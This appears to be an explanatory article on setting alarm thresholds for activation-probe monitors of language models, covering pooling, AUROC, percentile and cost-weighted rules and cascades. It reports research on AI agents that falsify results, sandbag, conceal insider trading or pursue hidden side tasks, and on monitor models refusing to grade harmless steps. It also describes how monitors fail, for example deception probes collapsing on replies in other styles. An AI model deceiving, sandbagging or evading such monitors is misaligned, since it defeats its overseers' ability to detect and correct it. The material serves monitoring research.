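# Choosing detection thresholds for activation-based monitors

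## What a threshold on an activation monitor does

An activation monitor computes a score from a language model's internal states while the model runs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold, T. AI companies and researchers build such monitors to detect, for instance, requests for help with a cyberattack or AI agents that falsify their results. T determines how many harmful cases the monitor finds and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Even when the score is good, a badly chosen T can produce more alarms than reviewers can handle or cause the monitor to miss every harmful case.

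### From activations to an alarm

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) monitored the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer.

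A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into one number. The simplest kind is linear:

s = w·h + b

The monitor's score for one token is s = w · h + b, where h is the list of the token's activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. With three numbers instead of 8,192, let h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.4. Then s = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. To find w and b, engineers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless and let an optimiser adjust the values until the harmful examples tend to score higher. The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little work. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run a second language model as the monitor. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024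 paper, found simple probes competitive in accuracy with strong text classifiers.

The probe scores every token in a conversation, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. Mean pooling takes their average, and max pooling takes the highest. Suppose five tokens score −1, −1, 4, −1 and −1. Their mean is 0 and their maximum is 4, so with a threshold of T = 1, the text passes under mean pooling but raises an alarm under max pooling.

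Which rule detects more seems to depend on where the harm appears in the text. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations where a wrong answer could do serious damage. Mean pooling was among their three best rules and the plain maximum did worse, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for cyberattack requests and hid some of them in very long prompts full of ordinary code. Averaging over that much code diluted the signal from the harmful request, so a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of these attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed under 2% of the long attacks but raised more false alarms on long harmless prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also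 average over a short window during training, so that one token with an unusually high score cannot flag a whole exchange.

Whatever pooling method it uses, the monitor produces one score, s, per case and raises an alarm if s exceeds the threshold T. The alarm may block the answer or send the case to a larger model or a person.

### Two error rates and a ranking

The table lists ten invented conversations in order of score. The last two columns show the results with 4 added to every score and T unchanged.

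| Case | Truth | Score s | Alarm at T = 1.0? | s + 4 | Alarm at T = 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | −2.1 | no | 1.9 | yes |
| 2 | benign | −1.4 | no | 2.6 | yes |
| 3 | benign | −0.6 | no | 3.4 | yes |
| 4 | harmful | −0.2 | no | 3.8 | yes |
| 5 | benign | 0.3 | no | 4.3 | yes |
| 6 | harmful | 0.7 | no | 4.7 | yes |
| 7 | benign | 1.2 | yes | 5.2 | yes |
| 8 | harmful | 1.5 | yes | 5.5 | yes |
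| 9 | harmful | 2.0 | yes | 6.0 | yes |
| 10 | harmful | 2.8 | yes | 6.8 | yes |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm. With the original scores, that is one in five, or 20%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, which is three in five, or 60%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point. Changing T moves both rates in the same direction. At T = 0 they are 40% and 80%, and at T = 2.5 they are 0% and 20%.

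Researchers often summarise a monitor with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a benign one. The table holds 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a harmful and a benign case. The harmful case scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

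That calculation doesn't use T. Adding 4 to every score leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.88, but all ten conversations now raise an alarm and both error columns of the operating point are 100%. Subtracting 2 instead lowers the highest score to 0.8, so every alarm in the original column disappears. The constant b in the probe's formula shifts every score in the same way, so it has no effect on the AUROC but, for a fixed T, greatly affects which conversations get flagged.

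A monitor with an AUROC close to 1 can also have a poor operating point. If 20 of 1,000 benign cases score above every harmful case and the other 980 score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.98. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% may flag only ten benign cases, so T has to be above all the harmful scores, and the monitor detects none of the harmful cases.

Real monitors come close to this. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a linear probe for agents that falsify things, with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive runs when T was set for an FPR of 2% on neutral turns, and 18.9% when T was set for 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, but the best one found only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. Gao reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant for a 5% budget. Gao's protocol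 specified at least 40 harmful cases, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Gao attributes the result to the fact that AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and benign cases, while an alarm policy with a small budget depends on the few highest benign scores.

### Why small false-positive rates matter

When harmful conversations are rare, even a monitor with a 1% FPR can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer opens about 126 of them for each harmful one.

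Raising the TPR to 100% only increases the share of correct alarms from 0.8% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct at a TPR of 80%, the FPR has to fall to about 0.008%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a computer site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits the usefulness of an intrusion detection system more than the detection rate does.

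How bad this is depends on what happens after an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues thought their probes were too weak to use alone when a false positive would affect the user, but suggested that an FPR of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first filter in front of a more expensive monitor. Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and a stronger second stage examines what the probe flags. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, it would flag 500 of the million conversations above. Only 100 of the million are harmful, so at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

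### Two meanings of calibration

McKenzie and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases that score 0.7 are positive. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) use it to mean choosing T so that the monitor meets a target FPR. A monitor can be calibrated in one sense without being calibrated in the other.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The analyst sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports an error of 0.093 for a monitor on hidden states, so its predictions were off by about nine percentage points on average. This error does not measure how many benign cases score above any particular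 T.

A threshold can be set to meet a target rate even if the monitor's scores are not probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, adjusted the thresholds of their earlier classifiers until the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cubing every score would make the scores meaningless as probabilities, but the same procedure would still find a T that produces the same alarms.

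This is why a hand-set threshold of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any particular FPR. Probes usually pass s through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 on the output is equivalent to T = 0 on s. It seems natural because the output looks like a probability, but it gives an FPR of 40% in the table of ten conversations.

A fixed threshold does not guarantee a fixed false positive rate (FPR), even if the monitor's scores are calibrated, meaning that 60% of conversations scored 0.6 are true positives. Suppose a calibrated monitor gives 100 conversations a score of 0.6 and 900 a score of 0.1. Then 40 of the first group and 810 of the second are benign, so a threshold of 0.5 flags 40 of 850 benign conversations, an FPR of 4.7%. If the traffic changes so that 500 conversations score 0.6 and 500 score 0.1, and the monitor is still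 calibrated, the same threshold flags 200 of 650 benign conversations, an FPR of 31%.

In practice, the scores are not well calibrated either. Developers often train probes on about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, which tends to make the scores too high for traffic where harm is rare. A case with a 0.5 probability of being harmful in the training mixture has a probability of about 0.0001 in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, provided that harmful and harmless cases otherwise look as they did in training. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite error on their evenly balanced test data, where the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. To pick out the cases where the probe was least certain, they took those around the median score because they did not trust 0.5 to be the midpoint.

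### Four sets of data

Every reported operating point depends on three sets of examples. The reference set is the data that determine how the monitor computes its score. For a probe, this is the training data, which determine w and b. For a monitor that measures how far an input lies from normal traffic, it is the stock of normal examples. The calibration set determines only T. The test set is used to measure how the finished monitor behaves, including its realised FPR, which is the false-positive rate on data not used to set T.

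Tehabsim and colleagues explicitly separate these roles. They train their linear probe on 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign. One of their calibration sets consists of 200 prompts drawn from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, after they removed any that were also among the benign reference prompts.

Removing the probe's training examples from the calibration set matters because training pushes the scores of benign examples down. If they stay in, benign scores look lower than they will on new traffic, T is set too low, and the monitor exceeds its false-alarm budget from the start. The effect can be extreme with a distance score, since an example is at distance zero from its own copy. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) drops exact and near matches with the probe's training data from its pool of 10,000 benign prompts. Another option when data are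 scarce, used in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is to split the data into parts, score each part with a probe trained only on the others, and set T on those scores, so that all the data can still be used for training.

Overlap between the calibration and test sets causes errors that are harder to notice. If an analyst sets T so that 1% of a benign set raises an alarm, and then measures the FPR on that same set, the result will be 1% by construction, even if the monitor would flag a third of real traffic. Harmful training examples in the test set inflate the TPR and the AUROC.

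Using the test set to make choices is also a form of overlap, even when no example appears twice. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, which they also used to set T. On the test set, the best of the 100 was often much better than the one they kept. If they had used the test set to choose, they would have reported that inflated score.

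Removing exact duplicates is not always enough to keep data splits separate. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one attack set shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so they built a new set of 850 distinct requests. Gao's general rule is that the analyst must specify what cannot appear in more than one split. For an AI agent, this is often the task, since the data may hold many attempts at it. Keeping the splits separate does not guarantee that T will work on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold from one dataset failed to carry over to another, and advises operators to measure the FPR on their own data.

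### Three ways to choose T

Researchers disagree about how to choose T from the calibration set. On the percentile view, which Tehabsim and colleagues follow, the operator picks a maximum false-alarm rate, alpha, and sets T at the score that only that share of benign calibration cases exceeds. On the weighted-error view, which Kramár and colleagues applied in work that informed the probes now running in Gemini, the operator gives each kind of error a weight and picks the T with the lowest weighted total. On the guarantee view, which Gao defends, the operator accepts a T only if the calibration data show, at a stated confidence level, that the FPR on new cases stays within alpha. Otherwise the operator abstains and sets no threshold.

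## Setting the threshold at a percentile of benign scores

To set the threshold T at a percentile of benign scores, an operator needs only benign conversations, which a running service produces in large numbers. Engineers have no examples of future attacks, so a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the attacks they have collected may catch far fewer of the next kind. A percentile of benign scores does not depend on which attacks they collected.

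Operators also know roughly how many alarms they can handle. A team that can read 100 of 10,000 conversations a day can accept an FPR of about 1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes operators as choosing alpha this way in practice. It cites Greenblatt and colleagues, who allowed human review of 2% of an AI agent's runs. Their limit covered all flagged runs, including harmful ones, but when misuse is rare, almost every flagged run is benign, so this is nearly the same as limiting the FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues use a 5% budget for comparison with earlier evaluations and a 1% budget as the more realistic one for deployment.

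A budget for false positives also doesn't depend on how common attacks are. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 0.8% of the alarms were correct. With 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 100, that share would rise to 7.4%, but the FPR would still be 1%. An operator who aimed for a fixed share of correct alarms would have to move T whenever the attack rate changed, and would rarely know that rate.

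### The rule step by step

1. Score n benign cases that played no part in training the probe.
2. Sort the scores.
3. Multiply alpha by n and round down. The result, k, is the number of calibration cases that may raise an alarm.
4. Set T to the score that has exactly k scores ranked above it.
5. Raise an alarm only when a score is strictly greater than T.

This T is the (1 − alpha) quantile of the benign scores, which for a 1% budget is the 99th percentile.

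Suppose there are n = 200 benign scores, and the eleven highest are 3.9, 3.1, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.65, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. With a 5% budget, k = 10, so the threshold T is the eleventh-highest score, 1.4. With a 1% budget, k = 2, so T is the third-highest, 2.2. A harmful conversation that scores 2.0 raises an alarm with the 5% budget but not with the 1% budget.

At a 1% false positive rate, a few conversations determine the threshold. Here, the two highest-scoring conversations account for all the false positives allowed. If a reviewer finds that they were really attacks and replaces them with ordinary ones, T drops from 2.2 to 1.9, and the monitor catches the harmful conversation that scored 2.0.

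The strict comparison in step 5 matters for the same reason. If the monitor also raised an alarm at exactly 2.2, it would flag three of the 200 cases, or 1.5%. Gao reports that a stored threshold file and an earlier rerun of one of his experiments used this looser comparison.

Software often places a quantile between two scores, and the conventions for doing so differ. In the example, any T from 2.2 up to just under 3.1 flags the same two benign cases. One common convention puts the 99th percentile at 2.21, and another puts it at 3.09. A harmful conversation that scores 2.6 raises an alarm under the first convention but not the second. At the 95th percentile, the two conventions give 1.405 and 1.495, so the choice matters much less. An operator can avoid the problem by using an observed score as T and recording its rank.

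Step 1 excludes training cases because the method relies on ranks. If the calibration cases and a new benign case come from the same source, the new case is equally likely to have any rank. This doesn't hold for training cases, because their scores are too low. If training lowered all 200 scores by 0.5, the 1% threshold would be 1.7 instead of 2.2. Six of the 200 undistorted scores are above 1.7, so the FPR on similar new cases would be about 3%.

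### Tied scores

The rule can fail when many benign cases share the highest score. Suppose a monitor grades cases from 0 to 100 and five of 200 benign cases get 100. Any T below 100 flags at least those five, or 2.5%, and T = 100 flags nothing. With a 1% FPR budget, the operator has to set T = 100, so the monitor never raises an alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes this as a saturation floor, meaning that if a share φ of benign cases reaches the maximum score, every threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least φ.

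Linear probes rarely produce exact ties, although software can create them by rounding high sigmoid outputs to 1. Using the raw score s avoids this. Language models that grade text often produce ties. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors, which read an AI agent's transcript and rate each step from 0 to 100 for suspicion. In one set of environments, 4.6% to 11.9% of the harmless steps either got the maximum score from GPT-6.1 Sol or were blocked by its provider, so this monitor had no usable threshold at a false positive rate of 1% or 2%. Nemotron-3 Ultra, grading its own steps, gave the maximum score to 1.03% of the harmless ones, which was just far enough over the 1% limit to reduce its TPR to zero.

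Refusals also caused ties, because the researchers gave a step the highest suspicion score when the monitor refused to grade it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to grade about 5% of the harmless steps, so it had no threshold for one of the two agents it monitored, even at a 5% budget.

### How far the realised rate can miss the budget

T comes from a sample, so the FPR on new traffic will differ from alpha. If a share alpha of all benign traffic lies above some fixed score, the number of cases above that score in a sample of n has a standard deviation of √(n · alpha(1 − alpha)). Dividing by n gives the approximate standard error of the realised FPR:

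SE ≈ √(alpha(1 − alpha)/n)

For a 1% budget and independent cases, this gives:

| Benign cases, n | Scores above T | Standard error (percentage points) | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.70 | 0% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The approximation is poor at n = 200, because the rate can't fall below zero but can rise well above 2%. A direct binomial calculation gives a 24% chance that the FPR on new traffic is more than twice the budget. With 1,000 cases that chance is about 1%. (The guarantee view replaces the approximation with exact bounds.)

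On average, the rule also gives an FPR slightly above the target. A new benign case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and k + 1 of those are above T, so the expected FPR is (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is 1.5% for 200 cases and 1.01% for 10,000.

Checking the result on a separate test set adds a second sampling error. With 200 calibration cases and 200 test cases, the combined standard error at a 1% FPR budget is about one percentage point, as large as the budget itself. Keeping the standard error of T's FPR to a tenth of the budget takes about 10,000 benign cases at 1% and about 100,000 at 0.1%. Benign cases are easy to collect for a large chat service but harder for a new agent product with few completed tasks.

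### Deception probes at a 1% false-positive rate

The best-known use of the rule is in deception detection. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on pairs of identical factual statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. They set T for a 1% FPR on ordinary chat responses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that the test datasets included role-play, insider trading that the model conceals, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

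*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. The reported TPR was at least 96%, so the probe seemed to miss no more than 4% of deceptive responses.

That second figure does not seem to hold up. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the method and could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all calibration responses. When Cooney and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the response averages instead, the TPR on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

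The direction of the change is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores, so the corrected threshold would be expected to be lower and catch more. Response length may be the reason. A ten-token reply with a high average adds only ten scores to a pool of many thousands, but it counts as much as any other reply when the threshold is set on response averages. Cooney and colleagues also point out that Goldowsky-Dill's team had found threshold selection unstable, and that changing the layer alone could alter the TPR considerably.

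Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on models trained to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The first probe followed Goldowsky-Dill's design, and the second read the model's activations as it answered whether it had just lied. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, but balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers left unflagged, was 0.52 for the first and 0.65 for the second. If both flagged 1% of honest answers, these figures would correspond to TPRs of about 5% and 31%.

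A language model that read the hidden reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is not directly comparable, because the researchers set that monitor's cutoff by hand, at 8 out of 10. They also chose test models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour, which favours a monitor that reads that reasoning.

### Which conversations count as benign

A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on Alpaca replies can give a different FPR on other text. Critics of the percentile rule object that it treats the benign sample as neutral, even though the choice of sample largely determines T. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions had encouraged it to play down problems. Suppose a tenth of a service's traffic is fiction and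 the monitor flags 20% of it, along with 1% of everything else. The overall FPR is then 2.9%, almost three times the intended 1%.

The usual reply is that operators should draw the calibration set from their own traffic, with fiction in its real proportion. This brings false alarms back within budget, but T has to rise, so the monitor misses some deceptive responses it used to flag. Tehabsim and colleagues test directly whether thresholds set on curated prompts hold for real users.

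A better calibration set can't help when the score no longer separates the two classes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain text. On the largest model, they fell to chance level when the replies were in other styles, such as pirate talk or slang. No choice of T could have fixed this, but retraining with four styles added to the data brought the average AUROC on four unseen styles back to about 0.98.

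Some researchers use benign data to re-centre scores. Natarajan and colleagues subtracted each probe's median score on Alpaca, so that a typical harmless reply scored zero. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team was trying to identify models that hid their abilities, and shifted probe scores so that the medians on a small set of benign conversations matched. This makes plots from different models easier to compare, because each probe's scores have their own offset.

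Subtracting the median benign score from all of a probe's scores doesn't set its false-positive rate, which depends on the highest benign scores. Subtracting the same number from the threshold T as well leaves every alarm unchanged. Two probes can both have a benign median of zero while their benign 99th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.5, so a shared threshold of 1 would give the first a false-positive rate below 1% and the second a rate above 1%.

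### Probes and text monitors at the same budget

The rule does not ensure that the monitor catches any harmful cases. Gao notes that, in his version of the rule, having enough benign cases to justify a threshold gives no information about the TPR. He separates whether the data can support a threshold from whether any valid threshold finds a useful share of harmful cases.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies AI agents that someone tries to recruit into leaking information, and shows how much the detection rate can vary at the same false-alarm budget. With T set so that about 5% of ordinary model calls raised an alarm, a probe caught most of the leaking calls in the development data but only about half in the test data. With a 5% false-alarm budget for whole episodes instead of calls, the monitor caught about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

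Defenders answer that no rule can guarantee a TPR on unknown attacks, and that a common FPR at least makes monitors comparable on known ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared monitors this way. They gave agents a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. They labelled every step from the first side-task action onwards as harmful and all others as harmless. The table shows results for three agents in BashArena, a set of computer administration environments. The EFC probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens, and the self-monitor is the agent's own model reading the agent's transcript.

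| Monitor | Qwen3.5-397B: AUROC, TPR at 1% FPR | Nemotron-3 Ultra: AUROC, TPR at 1% FPR | Kimi K3: AUROC, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFC probe | 0.980, 73% | 0.972, 66% | 0.991, 92% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976, 35% | 0.967, 51% | 0.967, 48% |
| Self-monitor | 0.957, 42% | 0.866, no alarms | 0.978, 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937, no alarms | 0.924, no alarms | 0.957, no alarms |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe and Claude Haiku differ by only 0.004 in AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many harmful steps. The self-monitor also catches more harmful steps than Haiku, despite having a lower AUROC.

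The best type of probe also depends on the agent. In a second set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73.0% of harmful steps on Qwen3.5-397B at 1% FPR. On Nemotron-3 Ultra it caught 29.1%, while a simpler combination of linear probes caught 45.6%.

These TPRs are probably somewhat optimistic for a deployed monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the FPR, so the FPR is 1% by construction. With tens of thousands of steps, chance error in each threshold should be small, though steps from the same run are not independent. The larger uncertainty is whether ordinary traffic would score like these harmless steps, some of which come from runs where the agent already had a hidden task.

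### What the budget leaves out

The percentile rule takes alpha as given and sets the same T however harmful a missed attack would be. On SHADE-Arena, raising alpha from 1% to 5% would increase the EFC probe's TPR on Qwen3.5-397B from 73.0% to 93.6%, but it would also increase the number of false alarms among the 16,896 harmless steps from about 170 to about 845. An operator might accept the extra reviews if a missed step could mean a stolen password, but probably not if it meant a slightly wrong calendar entry.

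Defenders of percentile thresholds reply that nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a missed attack, but the operator knows how many reviewer hours are available. They can also report the true positive rate at several review budgets and let the operator decide whether to hire more reviewers. This argument is strong when people review every alarm and their time is the limit. It is weaker when an alarm only sends the case to a second model, because the operator can buy more capacity at a known price, and how much to buy depends on the value of the extra detections.

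## Setting the threshold by the cost of each kind of error

An alarm on a student's question about sorting a list wastes a little time. An alarm on a security tester's question about a known software flaw may be an acceptable precaution. Missing a request for help with an attack can lead to serious damage. A false-alarm budget normally counts the two alarms equally and leaves out the missed attack. The weighted-error approach gives each outcome its own weight, so choosing the T with the lowest weighted total requires labelled attacks as well as ordinary traffic.

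False alarms can affect some users much more than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested text classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and other weapons. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder, graduate-level questions. An operator might accept blocking a quarter of a chemist's questions for the sake of safety, or might decide that this makes the service useless to chemists. The operator can make that decision explicit by assigning a weight to borderline requests.

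### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a share p of all cases is harmful, a false alarm costs C_FP and a missed attack costs C_FN. Let f₁(s) be how common the score s is among harmful cases, and f₀(s) how common it is among benign ones. Raising an alarm at score s has an expected cost of C_FP(1 − p)f₀(s), because the benign cases with that score become false alarms. Raising no alarm costs C_FN · p · f₁(s). The alarm is cheaper when

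f₁(s)/f₀(s) > C_FP(1 − p)/(C_FN · p)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. If it rises with the score, the best T is the score at which the two sides are equal.

If one case in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio at the threshold should be 0.9999/(1,000 × 0.0001), or about 10. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when a score is at least ten times as common among harmful cases as among benign ones. A case exactly at the threshold has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which matches the operator's willingness to accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent one miss.

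Finding T requires the two score distributions. Suppose benign and harmful scores both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign scores and 3 for harmful ones. The likelihood ratio at score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), which reaches 10 at s = 2.27. With T = 2.27, the TPR is 77% and the FPR is 1.2%. In a million conversations that include 100 attacks, the monitor misses 23 attacks and raises about 11,700 false alarms. Together, these errors are as bad as about 34,900 false alarms.

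### What F1 and Youden's J assume

Many analysts choose T by maximising a standard statistic instead of stating costs, but each statistic implies a cost ratio. For example, maximising Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR, puts T where the likelihood ratio is 1. By the formula above, this is right only if a miss is (1 − p)/p times as costly as a false alarm, which is 9,999 times when one case in 10,000 is harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, the same rule treats the two errors as equally costly.

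F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The denominator equals the number of alarms plus the number of harmful cases, so each extra alarm adds 1 to it. If the case is harmful, the alarm also adds 2 to the numerator. An extra alarm with probability q of being correct therefore raises F1 only if 2q is greater than the current F1. At the threshold that maximizes F1, q for a borderline case is half the maximum F1, which means that maximizing F1 weights one miss as heavily as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. This weight falls as the monitor improves, even though the harm from an attack stays the same.

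The table applies each rule to the bell-curve example, with one harmful case in 10,000.

| Rule | T | TPR | FPR | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise Youden's J | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 9,999 |
| Minimise stated cost | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 1,000 |
| Maximise F1 | 3.88 | 19% | 0.005% | 8 |

F1 also depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to benign cases in the data. On a test set with equal numbers of each, maximising F1 would give T = 1.46 instead of 3.88, and an FPR of 7.3%.

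### The Gemini threshold loss

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, state their weights openly. For each probe, they choose the T that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

loss = Σ(wᵢ · errorᵢ)/Σwᵢ

The researchers gave the miss rate a weight of 5, the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, and the false-positive rate on hard negatives a weight of 2. Hard negatives are harmless cybersecurity requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They wanted almost no alarms on ordinary prompts but accepted occasional alarms on hard negatives. Another reason they give for the weights is that "true negatives are very rare", apparently meaning attacks.

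A toy case shows how the loss works. Suppose an analyst has two candidate thresholds with these error rates:

| | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed | Loss with weights 50, 2, 5 | Loss with weights 50, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| T = 2 | 0.2% | 8% | 30% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

For T = 1 with the Gemini weights, the loss is (50 × 1% + 2 × 20% + 5 × 10%)/57, or 2.5%. This is lower than the loss for T = 2, so the analyst picks T = 1. If the weight for misses falls from 5 to below 3.2, T = 2 has the lower loss.

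The Gemini weights of 50 and 5 apply to error rates, and benign cases far outnumber attacks, so the weights don't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. Leaving hard negatives aside, minimising 50 · FPR + 5 · (miss rate) puts T where the likelihood ratio is 10, as in the worked example. The weights therefore imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one case in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is.

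The weight of 2 that T. Kramár and colleagues give hard negatives probably had no effect on their choice of threshold. Their overview of the data lists only two validation sets, ordinary prompts and short attacks. An appendix gives validation counts for several other sets, but not for hard negatives. The weight does affect the test error by which they compare monitors.

That test error also doesn't quite follow the stated formula. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, the published error rates and the stated weights give 3.1%, but the published test error is 2.04%. Giving each miss rate a weight of 2 instead of 5 reproduces that figure and others in the same table. It is unclear whether the same difference affected the choice of T, though it would have changed the answer in the toy case.

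Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the false-negative rates were extremely high, and they report results for both weights. The table shows test results for the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test error | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
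| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Some of the difference may come from the probe, because the researchers used the same loss to choose among 100 training runs. The weights also changed which type of monitor had the lower test error. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a yes-or-no answer without an adjustable threshold, so its error rates are the same in both comparisons. It had a lower test error than every probe with the higher miss weight, but with the lower weight its test error was 1.32%, compared with 0.88% for the selected probe.

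### Cascades and their two thresholds

With a single threshold T, the probe classifies every case, whereas a cascade passes uncertain cases to a language model that reads the text. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁. A score of t₀ or below raises no alarm, a score of t₁ or above raises one, and Gemini classifies anything in between.

Expected costs can determine both thresholds. In the bell-curve example, suppose a call to the second model costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm and the second model never makes a mistake. Passing a case to the second model then has the lowest expected cost when the chance that the case is harmful is between 1 in 100,000 and 99%. Below that range, ignoring the case costs less, and above it, raising an alarm costs less. These limits give t₀ = 0.73 and t₁ = 6.1. The second model reads 23% of the traffic, missed attacks fall from 23 to about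 one, and the total cost falls from 34,900 to about 3,500.

Almost no case scores above 6.1, so the probe practically never raises an alarm on its own. If the second model were less reliable and missed 10% of attacks, t₁ would fall to about 3.0, because flagging a high-scoring case immediately would be safer than sending it to a model that might let it through.

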